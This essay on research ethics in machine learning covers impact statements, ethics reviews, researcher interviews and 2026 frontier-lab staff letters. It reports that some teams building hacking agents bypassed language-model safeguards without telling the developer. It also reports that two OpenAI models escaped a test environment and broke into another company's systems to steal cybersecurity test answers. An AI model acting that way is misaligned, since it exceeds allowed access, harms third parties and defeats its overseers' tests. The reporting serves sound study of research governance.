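One way to judge an impact statement is to check whether its sentences would fit equally well in another paper. Among the statements that Nanayakkara and colleagues quote, one says that automation made possible by deep learning may increase unemployment. That sentence could have appeared in hundreds of papers at the conference. Another team, which had built an algorithm for community health workers, pointed out that it could plan for thousands of cases at once, which might tempt health services to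 replace the workers with automated calls and texts. The team added that if a worker entered data incorrectly, the algorithm could make a wrong recommendation. A team working on predicting disease from genes explained that its scores were more accurate for people of European ancestry, because most of the underlying studies had recruited them, and that this could widen gaps in health.

Nobody could have written the last two without thinking about how people would use that particular system. They are good evidence that someone noticed the dangers but weaker evidence that anyone weighed them, because an author can describe a danger precisely without ever asking whether it outweighs the benefit.

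Nine per cent of the sample said or implied that theoretical work has no foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences, but a slightly larger group of theorists named some. One team explained how its results could help designers of security tools stop people's online activity from leaking private information.

### When authors could choose again

For 2021, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory impact section with a checklist that covered reproducibility and research practice as well as social effects. One item read, "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" Authors could answer no without having their paper rejected for it. NeurIPS allowed an extra page for the new material, but any discussion now counted towards the page limit, so space spent on harms could not be used for results. The conference could also now reject a paper on ethical grounds, which gave ethics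 reviewers more influence.

Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues searched the 2021 papers and their appendices for phrases such as "societal impact" and found impact statements in 768, or 33% (*Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*).

| Papers | Rule at the time | What the papers contained |
|---|---|---|
| 100 highly cited papers, 2008–09 and 2018–19 | None | 2% mentioned possible harm |
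| NeurIPS 2020, 1,898 papers | Statement required | 90% had a statement |
| NeurIPS 2021, 2,334 papers | Statement encouraged, checklist required | 33% had a statement |

The rows measure slightly different things, because a paper could count in 2020 by describing only its benefits. The drop from 90% to 33% is still far too large for that difference to explain, and most authors stopped writing statements as soon as they were allowed to.

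The optional statements may be better evidence for that reason. In the invented example of 1,000 teams, 300 weighed the consequences. In 2020 about 900 teams would have written a statement. Even if all 300 careful teams were among them, finding a statement would raise a reader's estimate that a team had weighed the consequences only from 30% to 33%. In 2021 about 330 teams would have written one. If all 300 careful teams did so, the estimate would rise to 91%, but if careful teams were no more likely than others to write one, it would stay at 30%. The presence of a statement can therefore be much stronger evidence when statements are optional than it could be under the 2020 rule, but only the content can help a reader judge how strong it is for a given paper.

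Liu and colleagues analysed a random sample of 231 statements from 2021 and found that 26 (11%) proposed a way to reduce a harm. Five (2%) reported acting to reduce one. In one of the five, the authors identified the environmental harm of training large models and offered a faster algorithm as the remedy. Reviewers reward faster algorithms anyway, so the team might well have made the same change without considering the environment.

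Many authors left the problem to others. Some told practitioners to take "care" without saying how, and some left the matter to future work. Others argued that their method shared the faults of its subfield and added no new ones. That may be true of each paper, but if everyone in the subfield argues this, nobody takes up the duty that Politi would let the community carry.

In two papers, the authors argued that the good would outweigh the harm. Other authors named a serious danger but left readers to weigh it against the benefits. At least one team wrote that its work could help people develop biochemical weapons. Liu and colleagues say that authors who raise such a danger without explaining why the benefits outweigh it cast doubt on the value of their work. On Douglas's account, if the risk is real and they took no precaution, such authors could be in a worse position than those who never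 saw the danger.

The study also covers 96 ethics reviews of 50 papers, which NeurIPS made public for the first time. Accepted papers are overrepresented because the reviews of 215 rejected papers stayed private. In two thirds of the reviews, reviewers asked the authors to add something, and in 6% they asked them to remove something. In about half, they asked the authors to identify or discuss a problem, and in 27% they asked them to do something to reduce it. One reviewer of a paper without an impact statement noted that the authors could put one in their conclusion "without substantive changes to the rest of the paper".

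This makes the published version harder to interpret. A thoughtful paragraph on surveillance may record what the authors discussed at the start of the project, or what a reviewer told them to write a month before publication. The exchanges with reviewers can reveal more than the paper. When one reviewer objected to a set of images with known ethical problems, the authors agreed to replace it and explained that they had chosen it only because an earlier paper had used it. The original paper did not show how little thought had gone into the choice.

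### Habit or formula

Prunkl and colleagues give a reason to keep requiring impact statements even if the statements are poor. Writing them might, in time, produce "a generation of researchers who have grappled with thinking about impacts" and who choose their projects differently. If so, anyone who judged the requirement by the statements alone would miss its benefit to what researchers chose to work on years later.

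The same paper sets out the case against impact statements. Researchers may conclude that ethics is a formality to complete at the end, and readers may feel safer than they should. People tend to give stock answers when the guidance is detailed and are unsure what to write when it is vague. Company employees have reason to focus on small risks that do not threaten the business. By the time authors submit a paper to a conference, they have finished the research, so they can still change how or whether they publish but cannot choose a different project. Applicants for research grants face similar questions while they can still change their plans.

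But asking early does not guarantee better answers. Prunkl and colleagues describe an experiment in which a British funding agency asked nanoscience applicants to list the environmental, health and social risks of their projects. Very few mentioned the environment, and none mentioned future effects on society. Most wrote about minor risks such as laboratory safety, and told interviewers afterwards that they felt "out of their depth". The applicants who went further had brought in specialists from other fields. The experiment suggests that an empty statement can come from a lack of skill as well as a lack of concern.

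The NeurIPS figures partly support the argument about habit. Three quarters of the theory papers in 2020 included a statement although the organisers had all but exempted them, and a third of all papers still included one in 2021. Before the rule, almost none of the highly cited papers had mentioned harm. But the question was still on the checklist in 2021, and ethics reviewers had more power than before, so habit is not the only explanation. Researchers also put little effort into the first statements. In a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted to the 2020 conference, the majority spent less than two hours on theirs.

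Liu and colleagues raise the possibility that the rule builds the wrong habit. An author who repeatedly explains that a method's effects depend on its users may come to believe that those effects are not the author's concern.

### ICML's stock sentence

NeurIPS has kept the checklist, but ICML requires a statement from every author. For its 2026 conference, ICML used almost the same wording as NeurIPS in 2020 to ask for a separate section at the end of the paper, outside the page limit. It also supplied a text that authors may copy when the consequences are "well established" in the field. Authors who use it declare that their paper aims to advance machine learning and has many potential consequences for society, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here".

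In its *Research Ethics* policy, ICML asks authors to discuss risks directly tied to their work and to give a rationale for their decisions, but it does not expect them to cover every speculative use of a general-purpose method. This limit is practical, because a researcher with a new proof about optimization probably has nothing useful to add, and a forced paragraph would waste everyone's time.

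A reader cannot tell whether an author spent an afternoon on the question and found nothing unusual or copied the template text in ten seconds. The text is slightly stranger than the one NeurIPS offered in 2020, because its users affirm that consequences exist and then decline to name any. If careful and careless teams are about equally likely to use it, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the reader's view of whether a team weighed the consequences should barely change.

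The stock text does, however, make the other statements more informative. Authors who write their own statement choose to do so when the stock text takes no effort and is fully acceptable, much as NeurIPS authors chose to write statements in 2021. ICML gives authors a mild incentive to write their own by warning them that the stock text will be visible if a reviewer later flags the paper. Ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper, but the conference's chairs can in extreme cases. ICML also decided to publish the original submissions of accepted papers, along with the reviews, so readers can check whether a passage on harm was there from the start.

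Language models have made it less informative to check whether an impact statement would fit another paper equally well. ICML allows authors to use these models in writing, and a model given the paper can describe harms specific to it, so a detailed statement no longer proves that any author thought about the consequences for long.

### Music and hacking

*Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) covers the 2024 meeting of ISMIR, a conference on the computer analysis of music that gives authors an optional extra page for ethics. Of 133 papers, 37 (28%) used the page. Six of those contained only a note that an ethics board had approved the study, and two others did not discuss any ethical effects of the work, which left 29 papers (22%) that did. The statements averaged 169 words, the same as at NeurIPS in 2020, although ISMIR's were optional.

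The other conference, NIME, is about new musical instruments and interfaces, and it requires authors to include a statement. Of 50 papers from 2024 and 2025 that involved AI, 49 had one. Most statements were a single paragraph that followed the guidelines almost word for word. The guidelines mainly cover how the research was done, including funding, conflicts of interest, consent and animal welfare, and hardly cover what other people might do with it. Few authors went much beyond them. Some discussed ethics in the main text instead, so a thin statement does not prove that its authors gave the subject little thought.

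Barnett and colleagues also checked 25 prominent papers on systems that generate music, 20 of which had at least one author from a company. Thirteen had an ethics statement. Only two of the 13 mentioned possible copyright infringement, compared with 13 of the 29 statements at ISMIR. The makers of one system had collected about 50,000 songs from Spotify and argued in their statement that this was legal.

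Barnett and colleagues suspect that companies are wary of even acknowledging the copyright problem. If they are right, silence about copyright in these papers is a sign of caution rather than thoughtlessness. A company with good lawyers may have discussed copyright more than any other consequence, and left it out of the paper because of those discussions.

Research on AI agents that break into computer systems is a harder test, because the danger is obvious. Happe and Cito (2026), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that each introduced such an agent. Their scoring comes close to the grades of noticing, weighing and changing something:

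| What the paper reported | Papers (of 54) |
|---|---|
| The agent could also serve criminals | 31 (57%) |
| Harms weighed against benefits, with an explicit decision | 4 (7%) |
| A concrete measure against misuse | 8 (15%) |

The concrete measures included withholding the code for security reasons and giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. If general security advice also counts, the share of papers with such measures rises to 33%. By contrast, 91% of the papers described precautions such as running the agent in a sealed-off test environment. These precautions protect the experiment, but a criminal who obtains the agent can remove them.

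Papers that acknowledged the danger were no more likely to withhold material. Of the 27 papers that published their code or their instructions to the agent, 70% mentioned possible misuse, compared with 44% of the 27 that did not. Some teams may have published so that defenders could study the attack, as Grover's creators did with fake news. One would then expect advice for defenders, but fewer than half of the papers that published gave any, even general advice. Nine teams also bypassed the safeguards of the language model they were using, and none reported telling the model's developer how.

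Happe and Cito note that the gaps they found in reporting do not prove misconduct. One of them did the scoring, with two language models as a check, and a team may have taken precautions that it never wrote down. The gaps are still hard to attribute to ignorance, because more than half of the teams had described the danger themselves.

Most of these papers predate stricter rules that computer-security conferences introduced for 2026. USENIX Security, a leading conference, now requires authors to analyse who might be affected, weigh the harms, explain why they decided to go ahead, and list either their precautions or the remaining risks. These requirements go much further than those of NeurIPS in 2020. Happe and Cito still expect that the gap may persist, because authors can satisfy most of the rules by describing harms. They suggest that conferences ask authors what concrete steps prevent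 the harm and how much of it they are prepared to accept. Outsiders could check some of the answers, for example by looking for code a team says it withheld or by asking a model's developer whether anyone reported the flaw.

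## What authors changed after reviewers raised ethical concerns, 2022 to 2026

Authors choose which harms to mention in an impact statement, but when a reviewer raises an ethical concern, someone else has chosen the harm, and outsiders can sometimes see how the authors responded. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) compared 446 papers that had drawn such a concern at a conference, and had not been published there, with the versions made public later. In 17% of cases, the authors had changed the research in a way that addressed the concern. In the rest, they had changed only the text or nothing relevant.

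If a reviewer objects that a data set contains people's names, authors can change the research by deleting the names, or change only the text by adding a paragraph that admits the names are there.

### How an ethics flag works

Conference reviewers flag a paper for ethical concerns by ticking a box on the review form. In 2021, NeurIPS reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, and the organisers recruited 105 ethics reviewers to examine them. Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* that the organisers meant the reviews to be "educational, not prohibitive". Liu and colleagues found that ethics reviewers asked for added discussion. Some reviewers also wanted further experiments, a different data set or limits on sharing the code.

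The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which ranks with NeurIPS and ICML, handled flags more selectively. In 2023 its five programme chairs sorted through 190 flagged papers themselves, and ICLR reports that its ethics committee discussed at least 20 in detail. *Takeaways @ NAACL 2021* (Hakkani-Tur, Zettlemoyer and Rumshisky, 2021) reports that NAACL, a language technology conference, sent about 150 papers to its ethics committee in 2021. All three conferences could accept a paper on condition that its authors first dealt with the ethical problem.

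| Conference | Papers flagged | Accepted on ethical conditions | Rejected over ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAACL 2021 | about 150 | 7 | 1 (after conditional acceptance) |
| NeurIPS 2021 | 265 | 8 | 1 |
| ICLR 2023 | 190 | 5 | none reported |

The conferences rejected two of about 600 flagged papers over ethics. NeurIPS rejected one of the two because its authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes before the final deadline. NeurIPS accepted 16% of flagged papers that year, compared with 25.6% of all papers, but some reviewers had flagged papers simply because they disliked them.

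The 2026 rules are similar. NeurIPS (2026), like ICML, lets only conference chairs reject a paper on ethical grounds. At ICML, area chairs, who each oversee the reviews for a group of papers, sort the ethics flags. They can dismiss a flag, settle it with the authors or send the paper to two ethics reviewers. ICML expects that many authors will be able to settle the matter by adding "a more robust discussion of the risks" to the paper.

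Outsiders seldom learn that a paper was flagged for ethical concerns. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) promises not to label flagged papers publicly, and it lets authors decide whether to publish the ethics reviews of their accepted papers. Rejected papers stay private unless their authors choose to release them.

### Following papers after rejection

Unlike the other conferences, ICLR publishes every submission with its reviews, including rejected and withdrawn papers, and reveals the authors' names after the decisions. Nishi and colleagues needed such an archive to study what authors do once the reviewers who raised a concern no longer have power over them. Authors whose paper is accepted on conditions must satisfy the conference, but after a rejection they can submit the paper elsewhere and keep or drop whatever they like.

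The researchers collected 47,893 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2026 and found an ethics flag on 2,498 of them, about 5%. Their records for 2021 contain no flags, so the count starts in 2022. Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. Authors often change a paper's title, summary and author list before resubmitting, so the researchers searched a large index of publications for similar titles, names and terms. They narrowed 6,618 candidates to 601 likely matches, read each pair, and kept 446.

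For each pair of versions, they found the reviewer's concern, compared the relevant parts, and assigned one of five codes. "Methods" covers data, models, evaluations and experimental design. "Procedures" includes consent, oversight, and who may obtain the data or the model.

| What changed after the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing observable that related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
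| Mainly the wording, such as limitations or discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| Procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1% |

Some of the changes among the 76 papers in the last three rows were substantial. Some authors restricted access to their data or removed information that identified people. Others obtained consent or went to an institutional review board, a committee that oversees research on human subjects. Some added safety evaluations, checks for data leakage, or new procedures for the people who label data.

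The codes depend on judgement, and it must sometimes have been hard to tell whether authors had changed a procedure or only their description of it. Four researchers did the coding and met regularly to keep their standards consistent, but they don't report how often they agreed.

### Concessions that disappeared

Comparing two versions of a paper shows what changed but not why, so Nishi and colleagues read the complete review histories of 25 papers. They chose papers with different outcomes: 11 in which the research seemed to have changed, 6 in which the team already followed the practice in question, and 8 with no apparent change. Because they chose the papers deliberately, these proportions can't be generalized to all flagged papers.

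During ICLR's discussion period, authors can answer their reviewers and upload a revised paper, and reviewers can raise their scores in response. In these cases, authors often replied at length to the ethical criticism and accepted part of it. After the rejection, the next version lacked some of those concessions. Nishi and colleagues call this pattern frequent but do not count how often it occurred.

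Authors had good tactical reasons to behave this way. In most of the 25 cases, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, while the others discussed technical problems. In at least one case, the reviewer who stressed ethics gave the paper a 6, while those who had not mentioned it gave a 4 or 5. A team that wanted to do better next time would have concluded from those scores that it should work on the technical faults.

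If a flagged paper is resubmitted unchanged to another conference, the new reviewers might not notice the ethical problem. In 2021, two independent NeurIPS committees reviewed the same 882 papers. One flagged 23 and the other 22, but they agreed on only three. If reviewers at the other conference are no more consistent, the paper has roughly a one in seven chance of being flagged again. They are also unlikely to know about the first flag, since NeurIPS tells reviewers not to look for a paper's earlier reviews, which could reveal who wrote it.

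Authors have little reason to tell later reviewers about earlier ethical concerns. Rao, Payan and colleagues (2025), in *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review*, surveyed 2,385 people who had taken part in ICLR 2025. Asked to rank five effects of publishing rejected papers, about 41% ranked as most important the possibility that later reviewers might hold the rejection against the authors. Writing "a previous reviewer objected to our data, so we replaced it" would reveal that rejection. Nishi and colleagues want conferences to require authors to disclose earlier flags confidentially.

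A concession during the discussion period is poor evidence that authors care about consequences. Careful and careless authors both want the reviewer to raise the score, and a promise is easy to make if nobody will check it. A precaution that remains in the next version, when no reviewer is asking for it, is better evidence.

However, authors who later dropped a concession may have been sincere when they made it. Several authors had argued in their replies that the reviewer was applying another discipline's conventions. Such an author might offer a compromise to end the dispute and later return to the approach they had always thought right.

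The researchers invited 25 authors to an interview, and three agreed. One said the new version was "mostly similar", with extra tables and metrics, and that peer review served "mostly to filter out papers". Another had rewritten the introduction and summary but left the methods and results essentially unchanged. This author compared review to a "coin flip".

The remaining author is harder to classify. This researcher accepted several of the reviewers' concerns as "fair points" but thought the central criticism was about presentation. The team cut the part that had drawn the criticism, rewrote the introduction for computer scientists, and recruited 5,000 participants for another round of labelling. That is a large change to the research, but the author called peer review an "editorial process" and did not link the new labelling to an ethical concern in the interview. Someone comparing only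 the two papers could easily have credited the reviewer with the change.

All three people agree that a rejection mainly made them think about how to get the paper accepted, but three people cannot represent everyone who wrote the 446 papers.

### How much the 17% can bear

The figure could understate how often a flag changes what researchers do. It covers only papers that reappeared, so it misses any team that dropped its project because of the flag, a limitation Nishi and colleagues acknowledge. They found no later version for 1,411 of the 1,857 papers. If a tenth of the teams behind those papers had given up for ethical reasons, they would outnumber the 76 that visibly changed their research.

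Most of the missing papers are probably missing for more ordinary reasons. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports that organisers found 680 (54%) of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014. Nishi and colleagues found 24% of the papers they looked for, but 1,100 of their 2,498 flags came from ICLR 2026, which announced its decisions that January, so many authors had had only a few months to publish elsewhere. The search may also have missed papers that had changed too much to be recognised.

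Some flags were mistaken, and authors had no reason to act on those. At NeurIPS in 2021, two ethics reviewers examined some of the flagged papers, and in about 35% of those, both saw no ethical issue. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports that reviewers flagged 419 main-track papers the following year, and that the organisers found no apparent ethical issue in at least 103. More than 112 flags came with no explanation.

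If 35% of the 446 flags were also groundless, about 290 papers had a real problem. Even if all 76 changes were in those papers, the rate would rise only to 26%. The true share of groundless flags at ICLR could be higher. Nishi and colleagues studied rejected papers, and in 2023 ICLR gave priority in ethics review to papers with an average score above 4.5 out of 10, so a weak paper might be rejected before any specialist had looked at its flag.

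Flags from 2026 may also differ in meaning from earlier ones. That year ICLR treated breaches of its rules on language models, such as failing to disclose their use, as violations of its code of ethics, so some flags may concern how authors wrote their papers. ICLR also had to freeze its discussion period that year after someone leaked the identities of authors and reviewers, which cut short some exchanges in which authors might have responded.

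The 17% may also be too high. A team may have changed its data for technical reasons, or because reviewers at the next conference complained. It may have had review board approval from the start and mentioned it only in the second version, as the six cases of existing practice suggest. The study also has no comparison group. Without knowing how often authors act on technical criticism after a rejection, or how often they add such safeguards to unflagged papers anyway, one cannot tell how much of the 17% the flags caused.

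Authors who submit to ICLR, which publishes rejected papers, may also differ from other authors. In the survey by Rao and colleagues, 28.4% of authors said they sometimes avoid conferences that do this. Authors with something awkward to hide have an extra reason to avoid them, though most of those who explained why they do so mentioned bias against resubmitted papers.

These doubts don't make it likely that most authors changed their research and then published it. Among the papers that reappeared, few authors acted on a concern, and more edited their wording than changed the research. This is partly because reviews arrive after the research is finished, when a new paragraph might take an hour and a new data set several months.

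### What the unchanged papers leave open

The study provides much less evidence about whether the authors thought about consequences. In 2026 ICLR asked every reviewer who reported a possible breach of its code of ethics to explain it. Authors who have read such an explanation can no longer say that the problem never occurred to them. By Douglas's standard, if they then ignore a serious and unreasonable risk, they are reckless rather than negligent.

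Authors can weigh an ethical concern without changing their paper. If a reviewer accused a team of collecting web pages unlawfully, the team could spend a month with its university's lawyers, conclude that the reviewer was wrong and resubmit the paper unchanged. Another team could ignore the same accusation and also change nothing. Nishi and colleagues would correctly give both papers the same code, because they set out to measure changes. To tell the teams apart, a reader would need a record of their reasons, which ICLR's public discussions sometimes contain and the later papers usually lack.

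A visible change, like an impact statement written at a reviewer's request, is only weak evidence that the authors had considered the problem before submitting.

The results also apply only loosely to capability advances. ICLR covers all kinds of machine learning, and Nishi and colleagues do not separate papers about language models from the rest. Only a minority of flags concern what other people might do with a finished system. At NeurIPS, reviewers selected the category for harmful applications and impact on 52 of 265 flagged papers in 2021 and, according to NeurIPS (2023), on 76 of 395 in the main track in 2023, about a fifth each year. Many of the other flags concerned privacy, legal compliance or the conduct of the research. Bias, another common category, can also affect people after release.

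Papers on general methods are especially likely to go without ethics review. ICML tells its area chairs that they can dismiss a flag on a purely theoretical paper if the advance "could equally apply to many other applications". ICLR's 2023 guidelines kept papers on potentially biased technology, including large language models, with the programme chairs unless the authors had deployed the system or it posed an immediate harm. Both rules spare ethics specialists from debating remote possibilities, but they also mean that a team with a better way to train any language model could pass review without anyone asking about the consequences.

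## What researchers say about incentives and peer pressure

Papers and reviews record what authors did but seldom why, so several studies have asked researchers whether they think about the effects of their work and what stops them.

### At universities

Do and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at ten North American research universities. Half were professors, and the rest were doctoral students or postdocs. Nine worked mainly in AI or related areas. The team chose people whose research had led, or could lead, to systems the public uses.

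All 20 said that researchers have a responsibility to consider unintended consequences, and 18 had seen their own work cause some. Yet none considered such consequences proactively. They did so only when a form required it, such as a grant application or a conference's ethics statement, or after something had gone wrong. Ten admitted that they did not spend enough time on this, and four admitted that they spent none.

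Almost anyone would tell an interviewer that consequences matter, so it means little that all the participants agreed. Do and colleagues warn that participants may have seemed more concerned than they were. The same bias makes participants more believable when they admit to not considering consequences proactively, because people who want to look responsible have no reason to understate how much they think about harm. But the sample was only 20 people and was not random. Even if 14% of all such researchers did consider consequences proactively, a random sample of 20 would include none of them about 5% of the time.

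Many participants blamed the pressure to publish. Universities reward researchers for the number of papers they publish, and time spent considering possible misuse doesn't add to that number. One student said that technical and theoretical hurdles came first and that social effects were "never one of those hurdles". An associate professor said that people in AI can start a project and have a paper written in three months. A full professor said that junior faculty did not have "enough oxygen to think about these issues".

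Participants also lacked a method for considering possible harms. Designers have developed card sets that prompt teams to ask who might suffer from a product, but nobody in the study had used them. A new professor felt "so incredibly ill-equipped to do anything useful about it", much as the British nanoscience applicants had felt out of their depth.

Several people assumed that someone else was considering the consequences. Some students relied on their advisers to have already spotted any danger, while some professors believed that ethics courses had prepared their students. Others trusted their institutional review board, which one person said "eliminates most of the foreseeable negative effects" of a project. But American rules bar these boards from considering effects on society at large, and an AI project that involves no human subjects may never go before one. Politi would let the community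 take responsibility for considering consequences, but each of these groups had left it to another.

Some participants also used their good intentions as an excuse for not considering harm. "Researchers like us aren't trying to create something that could be harmful," one said. Another, whose research was meant to solve a social problem, thought that worrying about negative consequences "doesn't make sense for me". The team that copies voices to help patients could say the same. A language researcher was unconcerned about fake news, reasoning that anyone who wanted to produce it at scale would probably have used a different model.

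Of the 18 participants with first-hand experience, 13 described how it had affected later decisions, and three of these had dropped a project or an idea. One student changed research topics after reading Reddit comments about a video of their project. Another student's adviser had turned down an idea because it could have harmful uses. Dropping work for such reasons is the fullest form of consideration, but it produces no paper, so anyone who judges a field by its publications will miss it.

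Published papers can also omit harms that their authors discovered later. Two participants wanted to add a warning about harmful effects they had discovered only after publication. The original paper still has no warning because they found that they would have to retract it or contribute substantial new research to revise it.

### In company laboratories

Company researchers work closer to the public, since a product team at the same company may ship their results to millions of people. For *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan (2025) interviewed 25 people with experience at 12 technology companies, most of them very large, and used the findings to design an assessment form for such researchers. They found that four things shaped whether and how participants dealt with the social effects of their work: their relations with product teams, a culture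 that prizes innovation and speed, misunderstandings about what social effects are, and a lack of procedures and support.

Many participants believed that their research affects society only through products. This gave some of them a reason to think ahead. One, whose team's work had been largely theoretical, began to ask what could go wrong only once the company started building it into products. Another, who makes graphics software more efficient, saw no need to think about society at all because the users were other researchers rather than customers. But people outside the company can also read the paper and build on it.

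Researchers often did not know what became of their work. One, who makes mobile apps more accessible, said that non-disclosure agreements between teams in the same company kept them from learning whether a product would use their research. Another said that once a product team takes over, "you basically lose control". A third wanted to attend early product meetings to point out possible harms, but thought it would be "unfair to expect us to mitigate harms" when product teams misused the research.

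The researchers have a point, since nobody can weigh a use they have not heard about. Leaving the job to product teams would also be reasonable if those teams did it, but many participants reported that other teams ignored their advice. One had worked on AI models that describe images for people who cannot see them. By the time the researchers published a paper explaining the models' limitations, the product team had already built the work into new features to meet a quarterly goal. The paper's section on limitations may have been careful and sincere, but it came too late to affect the product.

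Other researchers kept their worries to themselves. A junior employee working on a face-swapping algorithm had thought about how people, especially users under 18, might misuse it, but said nothing because their manager was excited about the project and they did not want to be "a buzz killer". The newest member of another team preferred to talk about how their research could help colleagues, and feared that bringing up harms would hurt their career. A third participant said that earlier layoffs of AI ethics researchers had discouraged them and their colleagues from telling managers about possible harms.

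In the face-swapping case, an employee noticed the danger, but the concern never reached anyone with authority over the work, so by the standard set out earlier the organisation did not notice it. If the company published the algorithm without mentioning misuse, readers would wrongly conclude that nobody there had thought of it, and the manager might have concluded the same. This could have happened even if nobody had forbidden the employee to speak and the manager sincerely wanted to hear about risks.

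One participant's team scheduled several brainstorming sessions on each project and often wrote up the project's possible benefits, but it discussed harms only if somebody happened to mention them in a meeting. A team that works this way will find it easy to fill a page with benefits and hard to write more than a sentence about harms, and many NeurIPS statements looked like that.

Twenty-three of the 25 researchers confused the effects of research on society with the ethics of conducting it. When asked about social effects, one described how the team had protected the privacy of people in its study. Sixteen said they started thinking about a paper's impact statement only when the deadline was close. Their answers support the suspicion that many authors write these statements to get a finished paper through review.

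The interviews cannot show how common any of this is. Deng and colleagues found participants through personal contacts, mailing lists and referrals. All three researchers worked at Microsoft Research at the time, one as an intern. Participants in 11 of the study's sessions declined to be recorded, which suggests that some were nervous about their employers. People who agree to spend an hour discussing social effects probably care about them more than their colleagues do. The kind of silence the junior employee described may therefore be more common than the study suggests.

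### Staff of the leading laboratories in 2026

People at the companies that build the most powerful models are not acting out of ignorance or inexperience. On 28 July 2026, employees of these companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. The signers wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they were not yet asking any company to slow down. Their main worry was that AI systems might begin to design their own successors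 faster than people could understand or control them.

In *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signers on the first day. The list had 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had signed, as had the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

A signature on such a letter is weaker evidence of concern than it might seem. Anthropic's employees were agreeing with their own chief executive. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The same kind of peer pressure that kept the face-swapping researcher quiet could have encouraged people to sign. But 267 signers, almost a quarter, withheld their names, so some may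 have feared consequences.

The 70 public comments are more informative, because several signers described how competition affects their employers. Jon Wolverton, a Google engineer, wrote that the laboratories seemed "constrained by competition to minimize their work on catastrophic risks". Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic had seen the pace pressure laboratories "to cut corners on safety", though he did not think progress was dangerously fast yet. Another Google employee worried that the company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe more likely.

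One signer, Jacob Coxon, went further. He resigned in September after three years working on how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, also reported the replies of two colleagues who stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on aligning models with human intentions, agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within a decade. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

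Resigning is a much bigger sacrifice than signing a letter, so Coxon's concern is hard to doubt. Those who stayed may be just as sincere. A safety researcher who expects the work to continue anyway may believe that leaving would only make the work more dangerous.

Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that by November many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Some feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

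In reply, OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed a recent model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, to improve security.

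Two dozen sources are enough to show that a serious debate exists, but not what share of the staff is on each side. Worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter, and since Axios did not name them, readers cannot tell how well they knew the models. The companies' replies are also hard to assess, because a company gives up nothing by adopting requirements that "could" slow a release until they actually slow one. The delay to pretraining is better evidence because Anthropic had already accepted it, though its value as evidence depends on how long it lasted, which Mills's report does not say.

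Meanwhile, both companies have published mathematics produced with unreleased models, including Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Someone who read only the proof would learn nothing about the dispute over the model that helped find it.

These employees have argued publicly about the dangers, and most have kept working. Continuing to work therefore doesn't prove that someone hasn't thought about the dangers. The reason they give most often is that stopping alone would achieve nothing.

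### "If we do not, someone else will"

People use this argument to defend the claim that holding back is futile, because a rival will soon do the same thing, and the claim that a careful developer should stay ahead, because a rival would do it worse. Coxon attributes the second view to Anthropic, whose staff, he says, think no competitor would act as responsibly.

Whether holding back is futile depends on how likely a rival is to follow and how soon. Suppose a team has invented a method that criminals could use, and thinks there is a 90% chance that another group will publish it six months later. Otherwise nobody will for five years. The figures are invented. If the team keeps quiet, criminals will on average have to do without the method for

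0.9 × 6 months + 0.1 × 60 months = 11.4 months

out of the next 60. Someone else probably will publish, and the team's silence still removes about a fifth of the time in which criminals could use the method. The staged release of GPT-2 bought four to seven months by Shevlane's estimate, even though others did rebuild the model. Such a delay is worth something if people use it to prepare a defence.

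The same argument applies to benefits. If a rival would have published the method a few months later anyway, the team can take credit only for getting it to patients those few months sooner. Authors who promise cures in their introduction and then dismiss misuse as inevitable are applying the argument to harms but not to benefits.

The argument that holding back is futile is strong when another group is close behind and will go ahead whatever the team decides. A small improvement to a widely used technique often meets both conditions. These conditions are harder to meet at the frontier, where few companies can train the largest models and each watches the others closely. A company that releases a stronger model adds to the pressure its rivals cite as their reason for hurrying.

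*The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint* finds varied historical cases in which people delayed or held back technologies, including strategically promising ones that were considered nearly inevitable at the time. It suggests that we probably underestimate how often this has happened, because undeployed technologies are hard to study. It does not conclude that restraint over advanced AI would be easy or wise.

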